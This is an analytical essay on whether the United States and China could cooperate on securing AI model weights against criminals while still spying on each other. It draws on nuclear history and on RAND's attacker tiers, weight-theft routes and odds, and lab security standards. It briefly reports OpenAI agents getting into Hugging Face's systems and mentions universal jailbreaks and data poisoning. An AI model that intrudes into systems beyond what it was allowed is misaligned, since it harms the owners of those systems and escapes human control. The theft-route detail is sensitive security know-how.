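Washington and Beijing already cooperate in a similar way on other matters. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi still reached their agreement on human control of military action. Beijing calls the spying allegations then surrounding the American chipmaker Nvidia groundless, and Bessent said the leaders did not discuss them. Unlike that agreement, though, help with lab security might deprive the two sides of intelligence.

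By the earlier inequality, help is worth giving when Δ*p* × *H*, the terrorist harm it prevents, is greater than *s* × *W*, the value of the intelligence the helper loses. Dividing both sides by *s* × *H* gives Δ*p*/*s* > *W*/*H*, so the best help reduces the terrorists' chances a lot relative to the share of spying it ends. Suppose a full security programme would lower the risk of theft by 4 percentage points but end half of what the helper's spies learn. It is worth giving only if the spying is worth less than 8 percent of the harm. Advice on a few common weaknesses might lower the risk by 1 point and end a hundredth of the spying. That advice is worth giving unless the spying is worth more than the harm, but it provides only a quarter of the protection.

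### What the cautious proposals would share

The United States should talk to China about managing AI risks and reporting incidents but be wary of technical cooperation, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Many techniques that make AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. Research into how models work internally has sometimes inspired more efficient designs. Even help that worked as intended could backfire if it encouraged China to put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into its weapons.

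RAND argues that a few months' lead could matter even if China's skilled researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. The United States might also learn something, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. Experts who meet now would find it easier to cooperate later, as they did when Washington shared technology with Moscow for locking nuclear weapons.

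RAND was worried about leaking technology, which is a different problem from losing intelligence. A better badge system at a Chinese lab wouldn't make its models more capable, but it might keep out an American agent. Help with lab security therefore has to avoid both improving the lab's models and making the lab harder to spy on. Talks about how to write an incident report would probably meet both conditions.

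Bessent came closer to addressing lab security in May, when he said the two countries would develop best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest that the talks bring together technical officials from both countries regularly to compare how they test for and reduce a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to stop publishing weights would stay off the agenda.

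MacCarthy and Schonander's list of possible topics includes ways to "harden attack surfaces", which means closing off points where an attacker could get in. They mention this only in passing and don't discuss what either country's spies would lose. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each leader already had reasons for that policy, so the two governments had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

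Keeping chips off the agenda suits Washington better than Beijing, but China accepted that limit in the September talks. The choice of delegates may matter as much as the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva talks drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both sides, since neither delegation came from institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models.

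### Acting in parallel

Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government would reduce the dangers of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help each government do this better and see what the other was doing. Qi Haotian makes much the same proposal from the Chinese side, that the two countries begin with similar safeguards in parallel.

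Sheehan would decide what to share by comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability. Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Sheehan rules out trading safety measures for looser chip controls because safety takes sustained effort, which a government making a half-hearted concession won't provide.

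The approach doesn't depend on trust. American officials couldn't simply believe Beijing if it said it took some danger seriously, but a long technical conversation would often show whether their Chinese counterparts had thought about it. Without such information, Sheehan argues, leaders on each side will assume the other is racing ahead with no safeguards.

Applied to lab security, parallel action means that American and Chinese labs each harden themselves against the other country's spies, and both keep out more criminals as a result. Pessimists expect each country to do this alone anyway. The two views differ over whether talking about it would help. A government deciding whether to talk should count against the talks only the extra intelligence they would cause it to lose, because it will lose the rest anyway through its rival's own efforts.

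The talks might also replace some of the lost intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, who values dialogue because it gives "visibility into where China is going" and helps Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Semafor, however, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal as wary of an AI channel with China because it would probably involve theft of intellectual property. If Chu and Blumenthal are both right, each government has good reason to attend the talks but also to say very little.

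### Larger ambitions

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines, including on model theft and on the use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to hope for in the next round of talks. Each government could enforce a red line against theft by criminals on its own territory without giving up any spying, but a red line against theft by governments would require each to promise not to steal the other's weights. The middle view is attractive largely because it requires no such promise. Triolo and Qian's separate proposal, *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, calls for better institutions and clearer guardrails to keep the competition stable.

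Asia Society draws on Triolo's work but expects the process to take at least a year or two and to start with narrow measures. Biological and nuclear dangers are probably the easiest subjects, because neither the United States nor China wants such capabilities to spread to others. Lab security is largely a matter of cybersecurity, which is more sensitive because of American complaints about Chinese hacking. The NSA is an awkward participant in early talks because it is an intelligence agency, which breaks into foreign systems as well as helping to defend American ones. Leaving it out would make the talks less threatening but would also exclude some of the people who best understand how someone might steal from a lab.

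McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States should wait before seeking a larger agreement. He accepts that both countries want to stop non-state actors from making a biological weapon with AI, but thinks Beijing cares more about catching up. He thinks any serious agreement now would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it. He would therefore combine narrow safety talks with "maximum pressure", tightening chip controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to 18 or 24. China might then accept limits on its own AI in exchange for modest limits on America's.

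McGuire's essay leaves such limits for later and says Trump should not seek a safety agreement in Beijing. His plan for the first talks is therefore close to MacCarthy and Schonander's, though they present him as someone who would turn the dialogue into a negotiation over those limits. But a China that fell further behind under maximum pressure would also have more reason to steal American models, and might well see safety talks as part of that pressure.

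In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner propose that the two countries compete and cooperate at once, but with commitments that each could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They reject the simple rule that states should compete on capabilities and share everything about safety and security, because capabilities are too closely connected to both.

### Two claims the middle view depends on

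The first claim is that a lab can harden itself more against some attackers than others. RAND ranks attackers from amateurs to the most capable states, and for the middle view to work, a lab would need measures that stop those low on the scale much more reliably than those at the top. Cutting the number of employees who can reach the weights only partly achieves this. In the earlier example, it hurt the gang more, but it also cut the intelligence service's chance of getting in by more than half.

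The second claim is that some help reveals little about either side. This is separate from the first, because sharing a measure could reveal secrets even if the measure left spies a way in. If American engineers visited a Chinese lab to fix its network, they would learn how the network was built. If they sent a list of flaws instead, China would learn what American hackers knew. General advice to use stronger login keys would reveal almost nothing about either side.

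Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give some support to the second claim. They distinguish coordination, in which states pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities overall, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by putting a backdoor (a hidden way in) into jointly built systems. They conclude that states may be able to cooperate suitably on shared protocols and ways to verify what AI developers are doing. But they assessed research on AI safety, and a protocol for testing a chatbot is less sensitive than the layout of a lab's network.

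Sometimes a company can help with defence without being given any access. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Anyone can run an open model on their own computers, so a defender can use one without revealing anything to its developer.

### Whether narrow help would be enough

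Cooperation narrow enough to be safe may be too limited to improve security. Chinese and American labs employ excellent engineers who can read published security advice themselves. If a government shares only what its rival already knows, it loses no advantage, but it doesn't make the rival's labs any safer.

The record of American agreements with China gives this objection some force. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a 2015 pledge that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The pledge was short-lived and unenforceable, and neither side trusted the other to judge its intentions. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

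Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for AI talks. Risks from non-state actors ranked among the top four for feasibility and value combined. But the seven former US officials in the group gave only nuclear risk and one other topic a better than even chance of productive talks. That other topic was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which could benefit labs in both countries. The poll was tiny, and Kimmel chose people he knew or heard of through contacts. Still, the officials had dealt with Beijing, and they were more pessimistic on nearly every topic than the six experts from unofficial talks and AI safety work.

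In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. They model their proposal on existing talks between the U.S. and Chinese militaries about encounters at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, notify each other of incidents and review them together afterwards. A joint review of a theft might teach both sides a lot about preventing the next one, but the victim would also have to explain how the thieves got in.

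Supporters of limited cooperation can also reply that neither country has to secure the other's labs perfectly. Suppose terrorists have a 1 percent chance each year of robbing each of four labs in a country and a 16 percent chance of robbing a fifth, and that the chances are independent. Their chance of robbing at least one is about 19 percent. If advice on basic precautions cuts the risk at the fifth lab to 4 percent and the other four stay the same, the total falls to about 8 percent. The weakest lab may not be the one that foreign spies most want to enter, so helping to secure it could benefit both governments.

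The reply is convincing only if the weakest lab lacks something a rival can safely provide. If its managers know what to do but won't pay for it, foreign advice will do little. The thieves may also turn to the other four labs, which would reduce the gain. Sheehan concedes that parallel action might not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

### Where the three views part

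Optimists, pessimists and supporters of limited cooperation disagree on several questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Can governments guard model weights as they guard nuclear material, or do weights spread more like a bomb design? The nuclear argument for cooperation is much stronger if guarding them works.
2. Can a lab keep out criminals while the strongest intelligence services can still get in? If it can't, limited cooperation will cost more intelligence than its supporters expect.
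3. Does the country with the better models gain or lose when both countries harden their labs? One willing government is not enough if the other would refuse its help.
4. When intelligence agencies find a flaw that they could either fix or use, which do they choose, and have they weakened security that their own citizens relied on? Pessimists expect them to favour spying.
5. Have rivals worked together against a common enemy while spying on each other, and did the work continue after one caught the other?
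6. When rivals cooperated on nuclear security, how much access did the helper need, and did suspicion of spying stop the work?
7. Which kinds of help reveal little, and would any of them stop a capable thief?
8. Would a lab install security technology from a rival country, knowing that it might contain a backdoor?

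## Whether model weights are more like nuclear material or nuclear designs

Nuclear security is an encouraging precedent for AI. Model weights have something in common with both plutonium and bomb designs, and the precedent is different for each. Neither Washington nor Moscow had any use for the other's warheads, so each could guard its own as tightly as it liked without depriving the other's spies of anything they wanted. A sceptic can argue that this made nuclear security the easy case, which is roughly right about plutonium but wrong about bomb designs.

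### Who wants stolen plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes reactors or enrichment plants. A state with a nuclear arsenal already has such facilities, or a stockpile from when it did. One stolen warhead would add almost nothing to its forces, and getting caught with it could start a war.

A terrorist group might manage to build a crude nuclear bomb using information that is already public, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), so experts generally see access to nuclear material as the main obstacle. The international category of greatest concern starts at only 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. States mostly keep this material behind armed guards and fortified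 barriers.

A better fence around a plutonium store reduces the terrorists' chances by Δ*p*, while *s*, the share of a rival's intelligence that it cuts off, stays close to zero. Helping with the fence is therefore worthwhile even if the rival's spying is extremely valuable. The United States later helped Russia guard its nuclear sites.

### Fuchs and the first Soviet bomb

Rivals wanted each other's nuclear designs. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist on the British team that joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the first atomic bombs. In August 1944 he moved to the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, where, according to the Nuclear Museum, he specialised in implosion. This method, used in the "Fat Man" bomb, squeezes a plutonium core with ordinary explosives until it detonates. Fuchs passed information to the Soviet Union through a courier, Harry Gold.

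The United States didn't discover the loss until 1949, when it decrypted Soviet communications that exposed Fuchs, according to Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. British police arrested Fuchs the following February, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, but the Soviet Union still had the information he had given it.

Physics Today estimates that he saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Flerov, a Soviet physicist, said in an interview quoted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that spies had saved one or two years at most. A Soviet scientist had reason to play down the help, so it is reassuring that the two estimates nearly agree. Flerov added that Soviet scientists still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves. A terrorist group with the same papers would still have lacked the materials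 for a bomb.

### The dispute over the W-88

In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The public version of the Cox Report concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven thermonuclear warheads and that this had saved it years of work. The most advanced was the W-88, which American submarines carry. According to Garwin's *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, it has about 30 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb and fits in a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches across the base. China needed small warheads for the mobile missiles it was developing.

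The public evidence was thin. In 1995 an informant who had volunteered gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with design information on the W-88. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, but it is hard to see why China would advertise its own theft. The committee also argued that China had carried out too few nuclear tests to develop such warheads alone, only 45 compared with about 1,030 by the United States. Garwin points out that Britain also carried out 45, although it had American help. China had also gone from its first atomic bomb to a two-stage thermonuclear weapon in a little over two years, so its designers were clearly good.

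One committee member, John Spratt, objected that the Cox Report gave an exaggerated impression. In the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he wrote that the United States knew it had lost design data on only two warheads, the W-88 and the older W-70. According to the *Cox Report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, China called the allegations "groundless" and said it had developed the technology before the alleged thefts.

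American intelligence agencies took a middle position in the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999). They found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had "probably accelerated" its programme. But they could not tell how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from open publications, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research. They also saw no sign that China had yet deployed anything new as a result.

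Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, thought it extremely unlikely that China could use stolen information to develop a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests, which it had stopped in 1996. Garwin doubted that China would copy the W-88 even if it had every detail. The W-88's narrow cone makes it accurate enough to destroy missile silos, but China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States and aimed to deter an attack by threatening cities.

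China probably got some design information, and nobody outside its weapons programme knows how much it helped. But even according to the most cautious official account, China, itself a nuclear power, spied on American weapons laboratories for decades. The affair also ended a programme of exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories.

### Project Azorian

The United States once went to enormous trouble to get Soviet hardware. In March 1968 the submarine K-129 sank northwest of Hawaii with nuclear missiles on board. The Soviet navy searched for it and gave up, according to the CIA's *Project Azorian*, but the Americans found it 16,500 feet down. The CIA had a ship built to raise it and told the public that the ship was for deep-sea mining.

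*Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) reports later estimates that put the cost at as much as $500 million in 1974 dollars. Early on, senior intelligence officials gave the project about a 10 percent chance of success. In 1972 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other officials recommended cancelling it, partly because they expected less useful intelligence than the CIA did, but President Nixon went ahead. During the lift in August 1974, two-thirds of the wreck broke off and fell back to the seabed, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' memories. The CIA recovered two nuclear torpedoes and some equipment, and officials argued about whether these were worth the money.

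William Colby, who chaired the US Intelligence Board, sent Henry Kissinger a memorandum titled *Intelligence Value of Project AZORIAN*. Among the most valuable items the agencies hoped to obtain, he listed code machines, a missile and a nuclear warhead, which would give insight into Soviet technology and "weapon design concepts". The United States already had thousands of warheads and wanted this one so that it could take it apart.

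Rivals did want each other's warheads for the information inside, so the sceptic's claim that they had no use for them is too strong. But the CIA was salvaging a wreck that its owner had given up looking for, which is very different from stealing a warhead from a guarded bunker.

### Where model weights fit

| | Fissile material | Warhead design | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No, the thief has to carry it away | Yes, on paper or partly from memory | Yes, exactly, but only by computer |
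| Does the owner notice the loss? | Usually, if it keeps accurate stock records | Often years later, if at all | Perhaps never |
| Does a rival state gain? | Very little, if it has its own arsenal | Yes, it may save years of work | Yes, and it can use them at once |
| Can a terrorist group use it without an industry behind it? | Possibly, in a crude bomb | No, it still needs the material | Yes, on rented chips |
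| Can the owner recover it? | Yes, if police find it in time | No | No, because other copies may exist |

Model weights resemble a warhead design in four of the five rows. In the fifth they resemble plutonium, because a terrorist group could use them without an industry of its own. Weights therefore attract rival states as a design does and are about as ready to use as plutonium.

Nuclear states could deal with terrorists and spies largely separately. Guards at plutonium stores kept terrorists out without much hindering a rival's spies. Secrecy protected advanced designs from spies but did much less to stop terrorists, who could build a crude weapon without them. At an AI lab, both groups want the same file, the model weights, so any measure that keeps it from terrorists is likely to hinder the rival's spies at least somewhat.

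Model weights are in one way more tempting to a state than a nuclear weapon design, because the state could use them sooner. China would have needed tests and a lot of new manufacturing to field a copy of the W-88 warhead, whereas a state with a data centre could run a stolen model almost immediately.

The comparison with plutonium is weaker for terrorists than for rival states. Plutonium is the hardest part of a bomb to get, while a terrorist group that steals a model that explains how to make a pathogen still has to do all the laboratory work. A model that is good at breaking into computers is closer to a finished weapon. Plutonium also stays usable for thousands of years, but a stolen model's advantage may vanish within a year as open-weight models catch up. Both differences reduce the harm that guarding the weights prevents.

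Model weights are easier to guard than the Manhattan Project's designs were, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data, whereas Fuchs could remember the principles of implosion. A lab can therefore guard its weights rather like plutonium until they are stolen, after which they are as hard to recover as a design.

### Guarding the weights but not the know-how

The closest counterpart to a warhead design in an AI lab is an algorithmic insight, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The study, done for RAND, drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and identified 44 ways such knowledge can get out, including casual conversations and conference talks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, like Thiergart, think know-how is harder to protect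 than weights, because it is scattered across a lab's code, messages and staff.

Know-how is valuable because it lets a developer do more with the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because methods improved. A state short of chips could partly compensate by using a rival's methods.

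Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model, provided that whoever steals them has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had stolen the method before its inventors published it would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

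Most terrorists have none of these and could do little with a training secret. The exception is perhaps a cheap technique that a developer applies after training, which a small team might use to get dangerous abilities out of a model that anyone can download.

Limited cooperation looks more promising if weights are treated separately from know-how, because a government could help its rival secure the weights while still using spies to try to steal the rival's training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights much more strongly than its insights if it thought the weights were more likely to be targeted.

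Securing a model's weights also protects some of the methods behind them, because anyone with the weights can work out some of those methods. At the lowest security levels, most of the measures that protect weights also protect insights. No lab would agree to leave its best ideas exposed to a foreign intelligence service, but it may be unable to stop those ideas from leaking. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would get out even if AI labs had security as tight as Los Alamos.

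### Criticisms of the nuclear analogy

Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons can be instructive, since it helps to know that a policy which worked for plutonium would fail for AI. Many scholars think the differences are too great for comparisons like this one to be useful, but Hatz's point seems right here, because the case that weights pose a harder problem than plutonium depends on a difference between the two.

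Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, stress that AI is digital and mostly in private hands. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Intelligence agencies can fairly easily spot reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but little can stop a model from spreading once a developer has released it openly. Private ownership affects who has to pay for security more than it affects what spies and terrorists want. A government that promised its rival better security would have to get its own companies to provide it.

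Klyman and Piliero also observe that no clear line separates peaceful AI from dangerous AI, whereas a country can run a nuclear power station without making bomb-grade material. A lab therefore can't lock away a small, dangerous part of its model and share the rest. A rival also has more reason to steal the weights, since it could use them in its factories as well as its army.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that governments can control. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already moved many of them into China. This is a strong argument against expecting governments to completely stop AI from spreading, but a weaker one against guarding a particular set of weights, which only the developer has until someone steals or publishes them.

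The objection most relevant to what rivals would steal is that a stolen model might add little to what they already have. According to the AI Frontiers article, even a single old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, a state with models almost as good as its rival's would gain little by stealing the rival's weights, much as a state with its own arsenal gains little from stolen plutonium. A state far behind would gain much more. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting advantage. A rival without it would then have as strong a reason to seek a spy like Klaus Fuchs as the Soviet Union had in 1945.

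## Whether labs can be closed to criminals but not to the strongest states

Limited cooperation needs security that stops a criminal gang but only slows a top intelligence service. The most detailed public evidence on whether such security exists comes from RAND's 2024 work on protecting model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how well five classes of attacker could use each one.

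### Five attackers and five levels of security

RAND labels the classes OC1 to OC5, for operational capacity, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
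| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Disloyal employees have far less money than a syndicate, but they already have access, and stopping them takes a similar investment.

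Each class of attacker can do everything the weaker classes can, so a lab that keeps out the strongest states also keeps out gangs, but not necessarily the reverse. The middle view depends mainly on what a top-tier state could still do to a lab at SL3.

Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it. A lab at SL1 uses standard commercial security products and updates its software fairly often. At SL2 it encrypts the weights, keeps them on servers in guarded data centres and brings in outsiders to test its defences. SL3 adds strict limits on who can reach the weights and how. At SL4 the lab no longer relies on software for its most important protections, so hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, apart from the copies that serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab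 could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Routes that favour states

For each attack vector, RAND gave every class of attacker a score from 1 to 5, which stands for a range of probabilities. Four of the vectors show how much the gap between criminals and states varies:

| Route to the weights | Chance of success for OC3 | Chance of success for OC5 |
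|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees into giving access | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Using a large supply of zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know of) | 20–40% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Over 80% |

These numbers look alarming partly because they describe attacks on an average technology company at SL1. A successful attack also only brings the attacker closer to the weights, perhaps with several steps left. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. They disagreed especially about zero-days at scale.

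The scores for criminals (OC3) and the strongest states (OC5) are equal or one point apart for 21 of the 38 attack vectors. They are three or four points apart for only seven, including eavesdropping, armed break-ins and getting past guards and locks. So against a weakly defended company, criminals can use most vectors almost as well as states can, and the states' advantage comes from a few that take patience, money or legal protection at home.

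Under RAND's method, that advantage creates a gap between security levels. RAND assigns the measures against an attack vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above the minimum on that vector. In its table, nine vectors have the minimum score for OC1 to OC3 but a higher score for OC5, although RAND counts eight in the text. A lab can therefore meet SL3 without measures aimed specifically at those vectors.

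But a low score does not make a route safe, because each score describes a single operation. If ten syndicates each had an independent 15 percent chance of getting an agent hired, at least one would succeed about 80 percent of the time.

### Which defences leave the gap open

Installing software updates promptly is close to ideal for a government that wants to help a rival's labs keep out criminals but still spy on them itself. Updates stop everyone from exploiting known flaws, but they don't fix flaws that only an intelligence service has found. Physical login keys are nearly as good. They make it much harder to steal passwords by trickery, which hurts gangs that depend on it, while a state can switch to another method.

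Background checks should catch an applicant with a forged degree but are less likely to catch a qualified engineer who agreed years ago to work for an intelligence service. Decoy files can also work better against criminals than against states. Anthropic (2026) lists decoys, including fake model weights, among the safeguards it planned for its models. A gang that gets into the network might copy the decoy and set off an alarm, while a state with a source on the staff could learn which files to avoid.

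Other defences restrict anyone inside the lab, regardless of who sent them. If employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, a planted agent is as restricted as a bribed employee. A limit on outgoing data also slows spies and thieves equally. SL3 therefore reduces the state's advantage more than one would expect from the hiring scores, because a planted agent who gets the job may still be unable to take the weights.

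RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang has a 20 percent chance of getting through any one layer and a top-tier intelligence service has an 80 percent chance. Two layers cut the gang's chance to 4 percent and the service's to 64 percent. Four layers cut them to about 0.2 percent and 41 percent. With eight layers, the gang has practically no chance, but the service still has about a 17 percent chance.

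Adding a second layer lowers both attackers' chances by 16 percentage points. Adding two more lowers the gang's by less than 4 further points and the service's by 23. The early layers therefore prevent much more terrorism relative to the spying they stop than the later ones do. Real layers are rarely independent, since one bribed administrator might hold the keys to several, and the layers at SL5 are stronger than those at SL3. The pattern should still hold as long as the service is much better than the gang at getting through each layer.

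The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether security can stop criminals without also stopping the strongest states. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker. If so, helping a rival reach it would also end the theft of weights by spies. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, a government could help its rival with every measure on the list and still steal the weights. The middle view is right only if the truth lies somewhere between these positions, or closer to the second, and nobody has published a test that would settle the question.

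### Anthropic's graded standard

At least one lab has adopted a security standard that is meant to stop criminals but not the strongest states. In May 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security part of the standard should stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

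Anthropic left out state programmes that target it specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new kinds of attack from zero-days. It reasoned that the model would add little to these attackers' ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state that already has a weapons programme, but less convincing for a state-backed group, which may have a state's hacking skills without its biologists.

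Anthropic's controls would hinder most intruders. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It described these limits as preliminary but expected eventually to make them tight enough that it would probably notice a theft before the thief finished copying.

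Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope that same month. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or is allowed to request temporary access.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning. ASL-3 addresses the danger that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk.

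This seems to understate the risk of theft. One employee who posted the weights online would spread an unguarded model as widely as a jailbreak could, and Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but could not undo a leak. SL3 covers insiders with significant access, such as a senior researcher, while ASL-3 excludes them. Requiring a second person to approve access still helps, but the exclusion leaves an opening for states and for any criminal with enough money for a bribe.

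### What the labs say now

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons.

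Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security roughly in line with SL4 for more dangerous models. Such models include those that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for models that automate research includes ambitious projects to find defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

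In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for labs at this stage.

Under the July policy, security should match the strongest plausible attackers, with an unusual exception for those in a credible safety regime covering the industry. Developers and other actors inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Chinese and American labs both joined one, an American lab following this recommendation could worry less about Chinese theft. The exception makes sense for preventing catastrophes, since a thief who handles a dangerous model responsibly does less harm. But China's intelligence services would still want an American model even if Chinese labs had good safety rules, and an American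 lab would still have commercial reasons to keep them out.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also grades security by a model's capabilities. The February 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. It recommended the strongest protection for the models that rival states would most want, and a model useful to terrorists could have had weaker protection than RAND considers necessary against well-resourced terrorist groups.

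The graded standards of two leading labs leave a gap because the labs were deciding where to spend money and how much inconvenience their researchers would accept. Neither designed the gap to let spies in, and both expect to close more of it as their models improve.

### The SL5 standard

A task force is already working on SL5, the top security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March, with input from security staff at frontier labs. They want labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

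The draft groups its controls into ten families, from access rules and staff vetting to supply chains. It adds to an existing American government catalogue of security controls and focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new features in AI chips. The controls are meant to defend against an attacker at the OC5 level, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

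Under the draft, a lab would develop and train its models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in smaller enclaves inside that network, each within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft even if other defences failed. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the secure areas unescorted, and they would have to work in pairs.

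Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can protect long-distance links between sites from a state. They say the best methods for detecting poisoned data are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The draft requires labs to isolate outside data until software and people have checked it, but a rival that could no longer steal a model might still sabotage one with poisoned data.

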